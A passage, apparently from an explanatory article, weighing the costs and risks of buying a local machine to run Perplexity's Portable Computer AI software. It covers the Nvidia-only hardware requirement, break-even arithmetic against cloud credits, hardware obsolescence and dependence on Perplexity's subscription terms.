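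Buyers still have a reason to care about Perplexity's relationship with Nvidia, because Portable Computer runs only on Nvidia graphics, which rules out the cheaper Strix Halo machines from AMD's partners. There are technical reasons to support one maker first, and not all of Perplexity's products are exclusive to Nvidia. The company announced the June system alongside Intel's chief executive and has a version for Macs. But its choice of hardware for Portable Computer isn't evidence that Nvidia's is the best value.

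### What the buyer takes on

Buying a local machine replaces a usage-based bill with a fixed cost. This protects the user in a busy month, when a runaway task can no longer use up $200 of credits. But if the work stops, a cloud customer can stop buying credits, while the owner has already paid for the machine. A heavy user who buys a $6,995 Spark and saves $350 a month has recovered $4,200 after a year. If the project ends then, they need to sell the machine for at least $2,795, about 40% of what they paid, to break even.

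The risk of owning outdated hardware is smaller than it may seem, because much of the progress comes from new models that are free to download. The Stanford group found that accuracy per watt improved 5.3 times between 2023 and 2025, with better models accounting for a factor of 3.1 and better chips for 1.7. Someone who kept the same machine could have had most of that improvement, as long as the new models fitted in its memory.

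Dependence on Perplexity is a separate risk. The company can change the subscription price, drop support for older cards or move features to a more expensive plan, even when the software runs locally. A buyer who left could keep working on the same hardware with a free harness and an open-weight model, but would lose the convenience they were paying Perplexity for.
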